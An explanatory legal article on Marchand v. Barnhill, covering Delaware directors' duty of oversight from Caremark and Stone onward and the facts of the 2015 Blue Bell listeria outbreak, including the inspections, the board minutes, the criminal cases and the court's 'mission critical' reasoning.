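# Marchand v. Barnhill: the Blue Bell listeria outbreak and directors' duty to oversee mission-critical risks

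## What directors must oversee, and why suits over it usually fail

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court considered how closely directors must watch their company's risks. The case arose from an outbreak of listeria, a foodborne bacterium, at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries in early 2015. Three people died. A stockholder sued the directors, and a lower court dismissed the suit. The Supreme Court revived it because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for keeping itself informed about food safety. Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote in the opinion that food safety was "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell, and lawyers have argued ever since about which risks at other companies are mission critical.

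### Boards, and why Delaware

Stockholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, and Delaware's *General Corporation Law* places the company's business and affairs under the board's management or direction. In a large company, the board mostly directs. It chooses the chief executive, approves mergers and other big transactions, and leaves nearly everything else to officers and employees, most of whom the directors will never meet. AmSouth, a bank whose directors feature in one of the founding cases below, had about 600 branches and more than 11,600 employees. Oversight law concerns how hard directors must try to learn what their company's officers and employees are doing.

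An American company may incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs relations between its directors and stockholders. Blue Bell made its ice cream in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama but was a Delaware corporation. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are too, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*. Delaware took the lead in incorporations from New Jersey about a century ago, and company fees and taxes now bring in more than a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series* (2026). State officials describe their law as favouring neither managers nor stockholders, though they have a large financial interest in keeping companies content.

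Delaware's Court of Chancery hears corporate disputes first. It has seven specialist judges (a chancellor and six vice chancellors) and no juries, as the State of Delaware's *Why Businesses Choose Delaware* explains, and its judges give written reasons that later litigants can cite. Appeals go directly to the Delaware Supreme Court, whose five justices make the final rulings on Delaware law. The Court of Chancery developed the oversight duty in 1996, and the Supreme Court adopted it ten years later.

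### The duty in Caremark and Stone

Directors are fiduciaries, people who control something that belongs to others and must manage it for the others' benefit. They owe the company a duty of care, which is roughly to inform themselves and pay attention, and a duty of loyalty, which is to act in good faith for the company's benefit and not their own. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. The test courts apply is always more forgiving than the standard of conduct they hope directors will meet, so a director can fall well short of good practice without owing damages. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, a law-school text, illustrates this gap with a 2013 Chancery ruling.

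The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, but it offers less protection when they made no decision because they never heard of the problem. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court addressed that situation in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*, where employees had broken antitrust law without the directors' knowledge. The court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to set up "a corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoers. For three decades, one could read the ruling to mean that directors were safe from liability for wrongdoing they didn't know about.

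Chancellor William Allen (1996) rejected that reading in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to settle accusations over its business practices, chiefly that it had paid doctors to send it patients, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to supervise. Allen had only to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair, but he also stated the directors' duty. They must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system they judge adequate, so that news about legal compliance and business performance reaches them in time. He reasoned partly that any sensible board would want such a system, because the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 had raised the penalties for corporate crime and offered reductions to companies with compliance programmes. He left the system's level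 of detail to the directors. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never trying to have a system at all, would show the lack of good faith that liability requires. Caremark's directors had done far more than that, so Allen called the claims against them "extremely weak" and approved a settlement that included promises about procedure but no money for the company.

The Supreme Court adopted his test in *Stone v. Ritter*, a case about the bank AmSouth. Two swindlers had run a Ponzi scheme through accounts at a Tennessee branch, bank employees had failed to file the suspicious activity reports that federal law requires, and AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Justice Randy Holland (2006) restated the duty in the form courts still use. Directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to put any reporting system or controls in place, or if they had a system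 and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. AmSouth had a compliance officer who briefed the directors every year, a compliance department of nineteen people and a board committee that reviewed the programme each quarter. Federal regulators had concluded that the board and management did not oversee the programme adequately, but the stockholders still lost because having an inadequate system did not amount to having none.

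### Two kinds of claim

Lawyers call these suits oversight claims, or Caremark claims. The claims take two forms, one for each half of Holland's test, and a hypothetical company can illustrate both.

Suppose a firm runs only passenger ferries. Its board meets every month to discuss fares, fuel prices and a new terminal. No board committee oversees safety, safety is not a regular agenda item, and managers are not required to report inspection results to the board. The managers have a safety manual and a file of unfavorable inspection reports, none of which any director has seen. If a ferry sinks, the stockholders can bring an *information-systems claim*, which alleges that the board made no good-faith effort to set up a system that would report to it. The manual does not rebut this claim because it belongs to management, and the claim is about the lack of a board-level system, meaning a committee,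 schedule or reporting rule that brings the risk to the directors.

Suppose the same firm has a safety committee of three directors who receive a report each quarter. From two consecutive reports, they learn that inspectors have found one ferry's hull thinner than the law allows. They ask no questions, order no action and keep the ferry in service, and it sinks. The reporting system worked, but the directors consciously ignored what they learned from it, so the stockholders have a *red-flags claim*. If the directors had sent the ferry for repairs and the shipyard had botched the job, the claim would almost certainly fail, however many people drowned, because the directors would have responded in good faith.

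A committee that protects directors from the claim that they set up no oversight system also produces the records a plaintiff would use to claim that they ignored warnings.

### Why carelessness is not enough

In 1985, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the Delaware Supreme Court held directors personally liable for approving the sale of their company without properly informing themselves. The decision alarmed boards, and the state legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of the corporation statute. It lets a company include a clause in its charter that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, which lawyers call exculpation. According to the Federalist Society article *Lyondell Chemical Co. v. Ryan*, all well-advised Delaware companies now have such a clause.

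Under the Delaware Code, the clause cannot cover disloyalty, acts "not in good faith" or knowing violations of law. So a stockholder who proves that directors acted in bad faith may recover money from them, but one who proves only carelessness, even gross carelessness, usually will not. A company can extend the protection to its senior officers, but not for suits brought on the company's own behalf.

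This made it important which duty an oversight failure breaches. Allen had treated it as a breach of the duty of care, and Caremark's directors argued that their charter shielded them from damages. Ten years later Holland treated it as a breach of the duty of loyalty, reasoning that a director who knowingly neglects the job is not acting loyally, even if he does not profit from the neglect. Plaintiffs gained a claim that exculpation could not defeat, but they had to prove something much worse than inattention. Holland took his definition of bad faith from a ruling earlier in 2006 on the Walt Disney Company. Directors act in bad faith if they pursue some purpose other than the company's interests, if they intend to break positive law (statutes, regulations and other binding rules), or, as in oversight claims, if they intentionally fail to act where they know they have a duty to.

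Directors seldom write down that they have decided to neglect their duties, so a plaintiff has to ask the judge to infer it. The inference is easier when the neglect is more complete and the risk more obvious. A thin or clumsy effort suggests instead that the directors tried and did it badly. This is why so many of the cases depend on whether a board did nothing at all, and why plaintiffs work so hard to show that it did.

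### The hardest theory to win on

Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and both Holland and Strine repeated the phrase. He thought the difficulty was good for stockholders because capable people would be more willing to join boards if an honest mistake could not ruin them. In a footnote, he added that directors would choose safer projects if they were liable for failing to behave as an ordinary prudent person would, while investors who spread their money over many companies can tolerate more risk in each.

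Hindsight is also a problem, because every oversight suit follows a disaster or scandal, when the missing safeguard is easy to name. Allen observed that no rationally designed system would catch every violation, and Holland faulted AmSouth's stockholders for trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith." Courts have followed this reasoning even when the outcome was dreadful. Strine listed earlier dismissals, including a suit over General Motors, whose failures had killed customers, and one over Citigroup, which had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. General Motors had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the plaintiffs essentially complained that it should have been better.

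Most of these suits fail because the plaintiffs must concede that the board had a relevant committee, a rule requiring reports, or outside auditors. One objection is that the test lets a poor system pass as long as the directors made an honest attempt to create one. Strine acknowledged that some commentators would like the duty to demand more. Judges have answered that grading systems after a disaster would, in effect, bring back the liability for carelessness that the legislature allowed companies to waive.

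### From documents to trial

The law of oversight comes mostly from rulings on whether a suit may begin, and the order of events explains why.

When directors let a company incur a fine or lose its customers, any claim against them belongs to the company. A stockholder can bring it on the company's behalf in a *derivative suit*, and any damages go to the company. News reports rarely give him enough to start with, and judges have long told plaintiffs to begin with a *books-and-records demand*, a request under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute to inspect minutes and other company documents. Minutes that never mention a risk are the best evidence most plaintiffs will find that the board never discussed it. The documents can also defeat a claim. AmSouth's stockholders requested records and received a money-laundering policy that the board had adopted four months before the bank learned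 it was under investigation. Delaware amended section 220 in 2025 to make such requests less burdensome for companies, while keeping what the Delaware Division of Corporations calls "core documents" open to stockholders.

Next, the complaint must set out specific facts. Directors ordinarily decide whether the company sues anyone, so the stockholder must also either demand that they bring the claim or show that a demand would be pointless because they could not decide impartially. Plaintiffs in these cases take the second course, called *demand futility*, and in an oversight suit they usually argue that the directors would be deciding whether to sue themselves. Naming the directors as defendants is not enough to show that they could not be impartial, because any stockholder could then bypass any board. The facts must show that the directors face "a substantial likelihood of liability", so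 a plaintiff must make out much of the case on bad faith before questioning any witnesses.

The defendants then move to dismiss. At this *pleading stage* the judge assumes that the specific facts alleged in the complaint are true and draws reasonable inferences from them in the plaintiff's favour, but does not accept assertions without supporting facts. If the judge dismisses the suit, the stockholder can appeal to the Supreme Court, which considers the question afresh. Most oversight claims fail at one of these two points.

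A suit that survives a motion to dismiss moves to discovery, in which each side can obtain the other's emails and question witnesses under oath. The plaintiff no longer has a presumption in its favour, and silence in the minutes may turn out to have an innocent explanation, such as an unrecorded briefing. If the parties do not settle, a Chancery judge tries the case and decides what happened and what the directors knew. The parties may also dispute causation, since, as Allen pointed out, even an adequate system would not have prevented every loss.

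A court that lets a claim survive dismissal has not found that any director did wrong. Strine based his account of Blue Bell's board on the stockholder's complaint and the documents behind it, before any witness had testified. The 2019 ruling gave the stockholder the right to discovery.

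## The Blue Bell outbreak: what inspectors and laboratories found, and what reached the board

The Kruse family had run Blue Bell since 1919. Paul Kruse became chief executive in 2004 and succeeded his father as chairman in 2014. Under him, Greg Bridges, another family member and the vice-president of operations, oversaw plants in Brenham, Texas; Broken Arrow, Oklahoma; and Sylacauga, Alabama. Plant managers reported to Bridges, so news of a dripping pipe or a bad laboratory result would normally pass through him or Kruse before it reached the other directors.

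Strine relied on the complaint of Jack Marchand, the stockholder who sued, so in 2019 the claims that managers had ignored warnings and that the directors had heard nothing of them were still only allegations. The wording of the minutes, the public recalls and the findings of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal food regulator, were on record. The FDA's reports support much of what Marchand alleged, though some are milder than his summary of them.

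### Listeria in a cold, wet factory

*Listeria monocytogenes* is a bacterium that lives in soil, water, sewage and raw milk. Infection can feel like mild flu, but in old people and those with weak immune systems it can spread from the gut to the blood or the brain, and in pregnancy it can kill the fetus. According to *Novel Approaches to Environmental Monitoring and Control of Listeria monocytogenes*, the bacterium thrives at temperatures from just below freezing to 50°C, so a chilled room does not stop it. It also tolerates salt and a wide range of acidity. *Whole genome sequencing analyses of Listeria monocytogenes* describes a strain, from an unrelated outbreak, that persisted for a year in a milkshake machine in Washington State.

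Pasteurisation kills listeria in milk, but *Listeria monocytogenes Growth Kinetics in Milkshakes* explains that Blue Bell's ice cream picked it up afterwards from the company's plants. Inspectors care about condensation because water dripping from a pipe or ceiling can carry bacteria into a mix that will not be heated again. Freezing stops listeria from growing, but the bacteria survive in ice cream for long periods.

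### Inspections from 2009 to 2014

Marchand listed eight unfavourable inspections in those years. In July 2009 the FDA found condensation dripping from a caramel pipe into open tubs at the Texas plant, and more falling onto wafers for ice-cream sandwiches. Kruse replied that Blue Bell treated condensation as "a serious concern". Alabama's health department carried out five of the eight inspections. It found equipment on the floor and a damaged ceiling in 2010, then drips, standing water and open tank lids in 2011. It required five changes in 2012, ordered more cleaning and repairs in 2013, and found similar problems in July 2014.

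The federal visits were less damning than the complaint suggests. Marchand wrote that the FDA had cited ten violations in Texas in May 2010. The FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* (2010) describes ten items that the inspector discussed with managers, including a small drip, a torn bag of sugar, a spider, and workers who changed tasks without changing gloves. Staff fixed the drip during the visit, and the company had already rerouted the caramel line. The inspector did not issue a Form 483, the written list of objectionable conditions that the FDA gives a company after an inspection.

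Two years later, the FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* (2012) on the Texas plant listed no objections. The FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* (2012) on the Oklahoma plant shows that the inspector listed no objections on a Form 483 in 2011 and two in March 2012. The two were that a worker had touched equipment and then ingredients, and that some containers had dirty lids or no labels. After that, the FDA's *Blue Bell Creameries* page lists an April 2012 report on the company's separate snack plant in Brenham, but no other federal inspection until the outbreak. Texas officials inspected such plants monthly. On 13 March 2015, the day of the first public recall, Texas DSHS (2015), the state health department, announced that the Brenham plant was complying with food safety laws.

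A director who had read about all eight inspections on Marchand's list would have learned of recurring drips and careless hygiene, but not of listeria. The inspectors took no samples in Texas in 2010 or in Oklahoma in 2012, and the listeria warnings came from the company's own swabs.

### The positive tests of 2013 and 2014

Plants swab drains, floors and machine frames to find listeria before it gets into food. Investigators for the FDA (2015) later established that Blue Bell's Oklahoma plant had five positive results in 2013 and ten in 2014. All came from areas or surfaces that did not touch food. The laboratory reported "presumptive" positives for the genus *Listeria*, most of whose species are harmless to people. The plant never found out which species it had, so the results were a warning that the dangerous species might be present, but not proof.

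Managers responded by having workers do the usual cleaning more thoroughly. They did not test surfaces that touched food, look for the source, or work out whether the ice cream made that day was affected. Twice in 2014, a spot that workers had cleaned after a positive result tested positive again.

One of those swabs was taken on 15 April 2014, the same day the plant made a batch of chocolate ice cream in three-ounce cups. Kansas health officials later found *Listeria monocytogenes* in that batch. By then, Blue Bell had been distributing it for eleven months. The swab came from a half-gallon filling machine, so it does not explain how the cups became contaminated, but testing products after a positive swab would have given the plant a chance to find the contamination.

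The plant also tested for coliforms, a group of bacteria whose presence suggests poor sanitation. Oklahoma allowed no more than 20 per millilitre in finished frozen desserts. Six samples exceeded that limit in April 2014, and one reached 105.

### Managers' knowledge and the board's minutes

Marchand obtained the minutes through a books-and-records demand. They allow a comparison, month by month, between what managers knew and what the board heard.

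| Date | What managers knew | What the board heard, according to its minutes |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2014 | The Oklahoma plant had a positive listeria swab on 16 January and another from the same spot, after cleaning, on 23 January | Nothing about listeria on 29 January or at the February and March meetings |
| April 2014 | A second spot tested positive on 19 April and, after cleaning, on 25 April; coliform counts were high | On 29 April, a brief discussion of plant operations and "a good report" from the state's environmental regulator |
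| September 2014 | Listeria results were on their way to ten for the year | On 30 September, Bridges said that a recent outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| Mid-February 2015 | On 13 February, Texas officials reported listeria in two products | Nothing about listeria on 19 February |
| Late February 2015 | The company was removing those products from shops | On 25 February, Bridges mentioned a recent recall |
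| March 2015 | Health officials linked Blue Bell products to patients in Kansas; public recalls followed on 13 and 23 March | On 25 March, the board resolved to support Kruse, management and employees |

The September remark about the audit is the only mention of food safety in the 2014 minutes. The remark may have been accurate, but so far as the minutes show, the directors heard about the favorable audit and not about the laboratory's bad results. The "good report" in April came from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality and did not concern food.

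In 2019 the court was willing to infer from these minutes that the board had no reporting system. But Kruse testified in 2026 that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met every month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). Kruse belongs in both columns of the table because, as chairman, he was also a director, so the dispute is over what the rest of the board knew.

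### February to April 2015

The warning of 13 February was more serious than the Oklahoma swab results. This time the laboratory had identified the dangerous species, and had found it in food that Blue Bell had already sold. South Carolina's health department had alerted Texas officials, who told Blue Bell. Both products were made at the Brenham plant, on a line that the company had shut down for routine cleaning two weeks earlier.

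Workers swabbed the line on 19 and 21 February, before restarting it. Swabs taken from a freezer drain on both days tested positive for listeria, according to the FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2015) on the Texas plant. Blue Bell resumed production there on 23 February. On 9 March it found *Listeria monocytogenes* on a part of the line that touched food, and it never offered that day's product for sale.

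Accounts differ on what the company did about the ice cream already in shops. Strine wrote that Blue Bell began a "limited recall" on 23 February. The Justice Department's *Blue Bell Creameries Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $19.35 Million*, which draws on the plea agreement of May 2020, says Blue Bell told its delivery drivers to take the remaining stock of the two products off the shelves but neither recalled them nor warned customers. It also says the company again did not warn customers when Texas officials reported listeria in a third product, about two weeks after the first warning.

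Yet Bridges used the word "recall" when he spoke to the board on 25 February. He said that the FDA was working with Texas inspectors and that more should be known "within the next days or weeks". The passage that Strine quoted from the minutes does not mention listeria. The FDA's inspector had noted in 2010 that Blue Bell's staff called recalls "withdrawals", which may account for some of the confusion. But a director who heard there had been a recall would reasonably have assumed that customers knew about it.

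In March, tests matched the listeria in one Blue Bell product to the strain found in patients at a Kansas hospital. The FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Blue Bell announced a recall on 13 March. A second recall, on 23 March, covered three-ounce cups from Oklahoma. The board met two days later and adopted a resolution encouraging managers and employees to ensure that everything they made was "wholesome". In the text Strine quoted, the board did not set up a committee or ask for reports.

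Blue Bell extended the recall on 7 April to products made on one Oklahoma line since mid-February. On 20 April, after positive results from two plants, it recalled everything it made, including frozen yogurt and sherbet. It closed all its plants later that month.

### What the FDA found at the three plants

FDA investigators were in the Texas plant by 16 March. On 17 and 18 March, within a week of the first public recall, they watched condensation drip into ice-cream moulds, pints of mint chocolate and half-gallons of cookies and cream. The Oklahoma plant received the longest list of observations, with twelve, and the FDA's own samples there tested positive for *Listeria monocytogenes*. The cleaning water was not at the temperature the sanitiser's label required, wet wooden pallets had black residue, and workers were still handling food with dirty gloves, as the inspector had seen in 2012.

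The Alabama plant did somewhat better. According to the FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2015) on that plant, investigators saw a worker in a soiled shirt brush against an ingredient container, and a space heater fixed with duct tape beneath a chocolate tray. They also found that the plant's listeria testing, like Oklahoma's, left out surfaces that touched food and did not identify the species. Both plants used a written procedure with the same title, so the weakness probably lay in the company's programme rather than in one manager's carelessness.

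The 2019 opinion goes further than these documents on two points. It says the FDA found contamination in Alabama, but the FDA's form for that plant lists no positive listeria test. It also says the Oklahoma plant had been getting positive results for more than three years, whereas the FDA's figures begin in 2013.

A Form 483 contains investigators' observations and is not a final ruling. The company's plea agreement later supported some of these observations, including the problems with hot water and the deteriorating buildings. Other claims in the complaint were still supported only by press reports. For example, former employees had told journalists that spilled ice cream pooled on the floor of the Texas plant and that a supervisor gave instructions to reuse what dripped from a machine.

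### Ten patients in four states

The outbreak put ten people in hospital and killed three of them, according to the CDC count reported in *Blue Bell Creameries Knew About Listeria Contamination in 2013* (Lupkin, 2015). Five of the patients were in Kansas, three in Texas, one in Arizona and one in Oklahoma, and all three deaths were in Kansas. The 2019 opinion mentions only eight people because it follows the complaint, which counted only the patients in Kansas and Texas. The court had no reason to check the number at the pleading stage.

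*Infectious Dose of Listeria monocytogenes in Outbreak Linked to Ice Cream* (Pouillot, Klontz and colleagues, 2016) examines the Kansas cases. All five patients were already in the same hospital for other reasons. Four of them carried a strain indistinguishable from one in Blue Bell's ice cream, and the three whose food histories were available had drunk milkshakes made with that ice cream. The fifth patient's strain matched no other in the investigation. The researchers estimated that the ice cream in the milkshakes held only about eight listeria cells per gram, but every sample they tested from before the outbreak came to light was contaminated. The hospital had bought 55 per cent of the servings of that product sold to hospitals.

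Many people ate contaminated ice cream, but very few became ill. The first of the four Kansas patients fell ill around the beginning of 2014, more than a year before anyone recognised an outbreak, and investigators traced one illness elsewhere back to 2010. Only testing could have given the company an early warning, because reports of sick customers would have come far too late.

The Kansas strain also complicates the case against the board. It came from the Texas plant, while the fifteen positive swabs of 2013 and 2014 came from the Oklahoma plant, which investigators linked to the patients outside Kansas. Since only one of the five Kansas patients had an unmatched strain, at least two of the three who died carried the strain from Texas. Cleaning up only the Oklahoma plant would not have protected those patients. Directors who saw its results would also have had to ask whether the other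 plants had the same problem. Managers may have had reason to ask earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reports that a Blue Bell executive testified in 2026 about possible listeria in products in 2011.

### Layoffs and the rescue financing

Blue Bell laid off 1,450 employees and furloughed another 1,400, according to Dairy Foods' *What the FDA inspectors found inside Blue Bell and Jeni's* (2015). With its plants closed, the company was running out of cash, and it first looked for an ordinary loan. Then W.J. Rankin, a director and former chief financial officer, told his brother-in-law about the shortage. The brother-in-law was affiliated with Moo Partners, a fund controlled by the investor Sid Bass, and Blue Bell made a deal with the fund.

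Moo Partners provided a credit facility of $125 million. It also bought a $100 million warrant, which gave it the right to acquire 42 per cent of Blue Bell at $50,000 a share. The warrant threatened to shrink the stockholders' share of the company, which was their main injury in Marchand's suit. Moo Partners could also appoint one director with a third of the board's votes, and it chose the brother-in-law, Bill Reimann.

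In February 2016 Reimann proposed separating the posts of chairman and chief executive, and the board agreed. Kruse, who held both, threatened to resign as chief executive. The directors voted again and gave him back both titles, with only Reimann and Rankin against.

### The criminal cases

Blue Bell pleaded guilty in 2020 to two misdemeanour counts of distributing adulterated food. That September, a federal judge in Texas ordered it to pay $17.25 million, then the largest criminal penalty after a conviction in a food safety case, according to the Justice Department's *Blue Bell Creameries Ordered To Pay $17.25 Million In Criminal Penalties*. The company paid another $2.1 million to settle civil claims over ice cream it had sold to federal facilities, including military bases. A related investor suit was settled separately for $60 million in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell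 Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025).

In October 2020 a grand jury indicted Kruse on seven counts of wire fraud and conspiracy. The Justice Department alleged in *Former Blue Bell Creameries President Charged* that he had employees remove products from store freezers without giving the real reason, and that he told them to blame an unspecified problem with a machine if customers asked. Raymond (2020) reported in *Texas Creamery Blue Bell to Plead Guilty, Pay $19M over Listeria Outbreak* that Kruse's lawyer said he was innocent and that he and his colleagues "did the best they could with the information they had at the time".

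The fraud case went to trial in August 2022 and ended without a verdict, with jurors split ten to two in Kruse's favour, according to Food Safety News' *Plea deal frees retired Blue Bell president from jail time* (2023). Prosecutors planned a second trial but agreed to a plea deal in March 2023. Kruse pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour and paid a $100,000 fine, and the government dropped the fraud charges. He admitted that Blue Bell had shipped contaminated ice cream between 1 January and 13 March 2015, according to DairyReporter's *Ex-Blue Bell boss Paul Kruse strikes plea deal* (2023). The misdemeanour, unlike fraud, does not require an intent to deceive.

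## The 2019 decision: what the court required and why

Jack Marchand owned twenty-nine shares in Blue Bell's parent company when he sued in August 2017. He claimed that Kruse and Bridges, as managers, had knowingly disregarded the risk of contamination. He also alleged that every director except Reimann, who had joined the board after the outbreak, had breached the duty of oversight. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights of the Court of Chancery dismissed both claims in September 2018. Nine months later the Supreme Court reversed both dismissals.

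Slights had already let another suit over the same outbreak, *Wenske v. Blue Bell Creameries*, go ahead in July 2018. Blue Bell's ice-cream business was a partnership with outside investors, and the partnership agreement required the company that ran it to use its best efforts to follow sound industry practice. Slights allowed the investors to sue for breach of that promise, which he later compared to a negligence standard. Marchand held shares in a corporation whose directors had made no such promise, so he had to show bad faith. Dirty plants could breach the partnership agreement even if no director had been disloyal.

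### The case for dismissal

Slights began with the words "utterly failed" in *Stone v. Ritter*. He thought the Supreme Court had chosen "utterly" deliberately, and he quoted a dictionary that defines it as absolute or total. Marchand therefore had to plead specific facts showing that Blue Bell had no system at all, but the company seemed to have several.

Marchand had described the rules that food makers must follow, but he did not allege that Blue Bell had failed to set up the monitoring those rules required. The FDA reports he relied on mentioned a sanitation manual, training in hand-washing and food handling, a procedure for investigating customer complaints, swabs of the plants and practice recalls. Blue Bell also paid an outside laboratory to test for contamination and an outside firm, Silliker, to audit its sanitation. Some of these controls had evidently worked. When the FDA saw condensation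 dripping onto wafers in July 2009, Blue Bell fitted steel shrouds around the filling machines the same day, and the FDA verified the repair.

The board could also learn about the plants from Bridges and Kruse, who were both directors. One or the other regularly spoke about operations at board meetings. In June 2014 Bridges told the directors about an oven overhaul and a planned July tour of the new cold-storage area. In October, a month after he said that the Silliker audit had gone well, he reported that the company had "scored well on recent third party audits". The minutes don't record who those auditors were or what they had examined, and the Supreme Court's opinion doesn't mention the remark.

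Marchand mainly criticized the board for having no health and safety committee. In two earlier rulings, Chancery judges had said that the lack of an audit committee might be evidence of failed oversight when a company's accounts turned out to be wrong. But Marchand could cite no case that required a committee for every risk, and Slights saw even less need for one where managers were already controlling the risk and reporting on operations.

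He concluded that Marchand was really challenging how well the controls had worked, not whether they existed. General Motors' stockholders had made much the same argument after defective ignition switches killed drivers, and in 2016 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their suit.

Slights could not tell whether Marchand also meant to bring a red-flags claim. If he did, it failed, because his case was that the directors had not seen the crisis coming, and directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received. The directors' lawyers say in *Appellees' Answering Brief* (Dudderar, Dunkelberger and colleagues, 2019) that Marchand dropped that theory on appeal. The appeal on the oversight claim therefore concerned only whether the board had set up a monitoring system.

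### A system for the board, about food safety

The Supreme Court was unanimous, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Strine applied the same *Stone* test as Slights and agreed that a court should not judge the quality of a monitoring system in hindsight. But Slights had accepted controls anywhere in the company, together with general reports to the board, while Strine looked for a board-level system that dealt with food safety.

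*Caremark* supported Strine's focus on a board-level system, since the system Allen described there was meant to inform the board. A laboratory report that never gets past the vice-president does not serve that purpose, even if the laboratory is good. The duty also belongs to the directors personally, so the court has to ask what they did. Strine wrote that the board must "try" to put a reasonable board-level system in place.

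From the minutes and other company documents that Marchand had obtained, Strine drew six facts about the period before the outbreak:

- The board had no committee that dealt with food safety.
- No regular process or protocol required managers to keep the board informed about food-safety practices, risks or reports.
- The board had no schedule for considering food-safety risks regularly, such as every quarter or twice a year.
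- Managers received reports that were red flags, or at least yellow ones, and the minutes contain no evidence that they told the board.
- Managers gave the board some favourable information about food safety, but not the important reports that presented a much different picture.
- The minutes do not suggest that the board ever discussed food safety regularly.

The facts are stronger together than separately. The lack of a committee would matter little if managers had brought the bad laboratory results to the board anyway. The managers' silence would be easier for the directors to excuse if the board had required reports and the managers had broken that rule. Managers did so in *Desimone v. Barrows*, a 2007 case that Strine cited, by deliberately hiding the backdating of stock options from the board's audit committee, and the directors won. Blue Bell's directors could not use that excuse because,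 on the facts Marchand pleaded, the board had no reporting rule.

Slights had stressed that a plaintiff must plead that directors knew they were failing in their duty. None of the six facts is direct evidence of what any director was thinking, but Strine inferred their knowledge from the importance of food safety. Directors of an ice-cream company know that it has to sell safe ice cream. If they make no effort to find out whether it does, a judge can reasonably infer that they are knowingly neglecting their duty. The same neglect of a minor subject, such as the company's trademark filings, would more likely be unintentional.

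Most directors have to rely on managers for information. The law firm Goodwin worried that, because of this inference, a director who does so in good faith may be unable to get a suit dismissed if the records do not show the board's involvement. Goodwin suggested that the ruling might be a case of "bad facts making bad law". The concern is fair, but the inference is narrower than Goodwin implies. A board that tells managers what to report and relies on them to do so has a kind of reporting system. Strine objected that Blue Bell's board apparently did not expect anyone to report to it on food safety.

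### Why compliance and talk of "operations" were not enough

The directors' lawyers argued that a court should ask only whether any controls existed, not whether they were adequate. Dudderar and colleagues wrote that Blue Bell had a comprehensive compliance programme, and pointed out that the FDA regularly inspected the plants and made its reports public. They also objected that Marchand had never explained how the positive swabs of 2013 and 2014 were connected to the 2015 contamination.

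Strine did not dispute that the manuals, audits and inspections existed, but said that regulatory rules of this kind are not usually directed at boards. Compliance showed at best that Blue Bell's managers were doing, "in a nominal way", what the law required of them. It did not show that the directors had done anything, and neither did the inspections, because inspectors gave their results to managers. On the directors' argument, a board could satisfy its own duty simply by being in a regulated industry, and the best-protected boards would be those whose products are dangerous enough for governments to inspect.

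The argument about "operations" fared worse. Strine called it "telling" that the directors relied on managers' regular reports on operational issues. He reasoned that managers at any company are likely to mention some operational issue at every board meeting, so if that counted as a reporting system, every board would have one and the duty would be a "chimera". He also noted that Blue Bell's managers had discussed operations "in [their] discretion". In his account of the facts, the board did not require managers to deliver key food-safety reports on a "consistent and mandatory basis". That left the managers, who had the most reason to prefer good news, to decide what the directors heard.

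Boards in the earlier cases had more evidence of oversight. AmSouth's had a committee and a regular compliance report. In *City of Birmingham v. Good*, a 2017 case about pollution from Duke Energy's coal-ash ponds, managers had told the board about problems with the ponds and what the company was doing about them. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of that suit because the directors had been following the problem, even though the company had not solved it. In *Guttman v. Huang*, a 2003 case about accounting at the chip maker Nvidia, the plaintiff lost instead because he had pleaded no specific facts about how the audit committee worked, so the judge could not infer that it was failing.

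This comparison is less secure on outside auditors. Strine listed a board's use of them among the reasons earlier claims had failed, and Blue Bell had an outside auditor whose result did reach the board. He evidently thought that Bridges telling the board in one sentence that an audit "went well" did not count as the board using an auditor. That seems right, but it leaves open how little would have been enough. If Silliker had sent the directors a two-page summary every September because a board rule required it, Marchand would probably have lost, and the summary might have been just as reassuring as what Bridges said.

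### The "mission critical" sentence

The phrase "mission critical", which made the opinion famous, appears in it once. After rejecting the argument about operations, Strine wrote that directors must try to set up a reasonable system for monitoring the company's "central compliance risks". The next sentence reads: "In Blue Bell's case, food safety was essential and mission critical." He did not define the phrase or cite an earlier case for it. He then said that Marchand had pleaded facts supporting an inference that no board-level system existed.

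He also called food safety a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business, one of the most central issues at the company, and, in the closing paragraph, the "obviously most central" issue of consumer safety and legal compliance. The varied wording suggests that he was emphatically describing Blue Bell's situation rather than coining a term. But lawyers needed a short name for risks that a board must monitor for itself, and "mission critical" was the most memorable of his phrases.

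The surrounding passages give some idea of what he meant. Strine described Blue Bell as a monoline company, though he conceded in a footnote that it also made frozen yogurt. It could thrive only if customers trusted its ice cream to be safe. The law regulated that safety heavily, and a failure could kill people, as it already had. Strine did not say which of these facts were necessary. Goodwin observed that a company with many products may find it harder to identify one risk of this kind. The opinion does not require there to be only one, since Strine wrote of central compliance "risks" in the plural.

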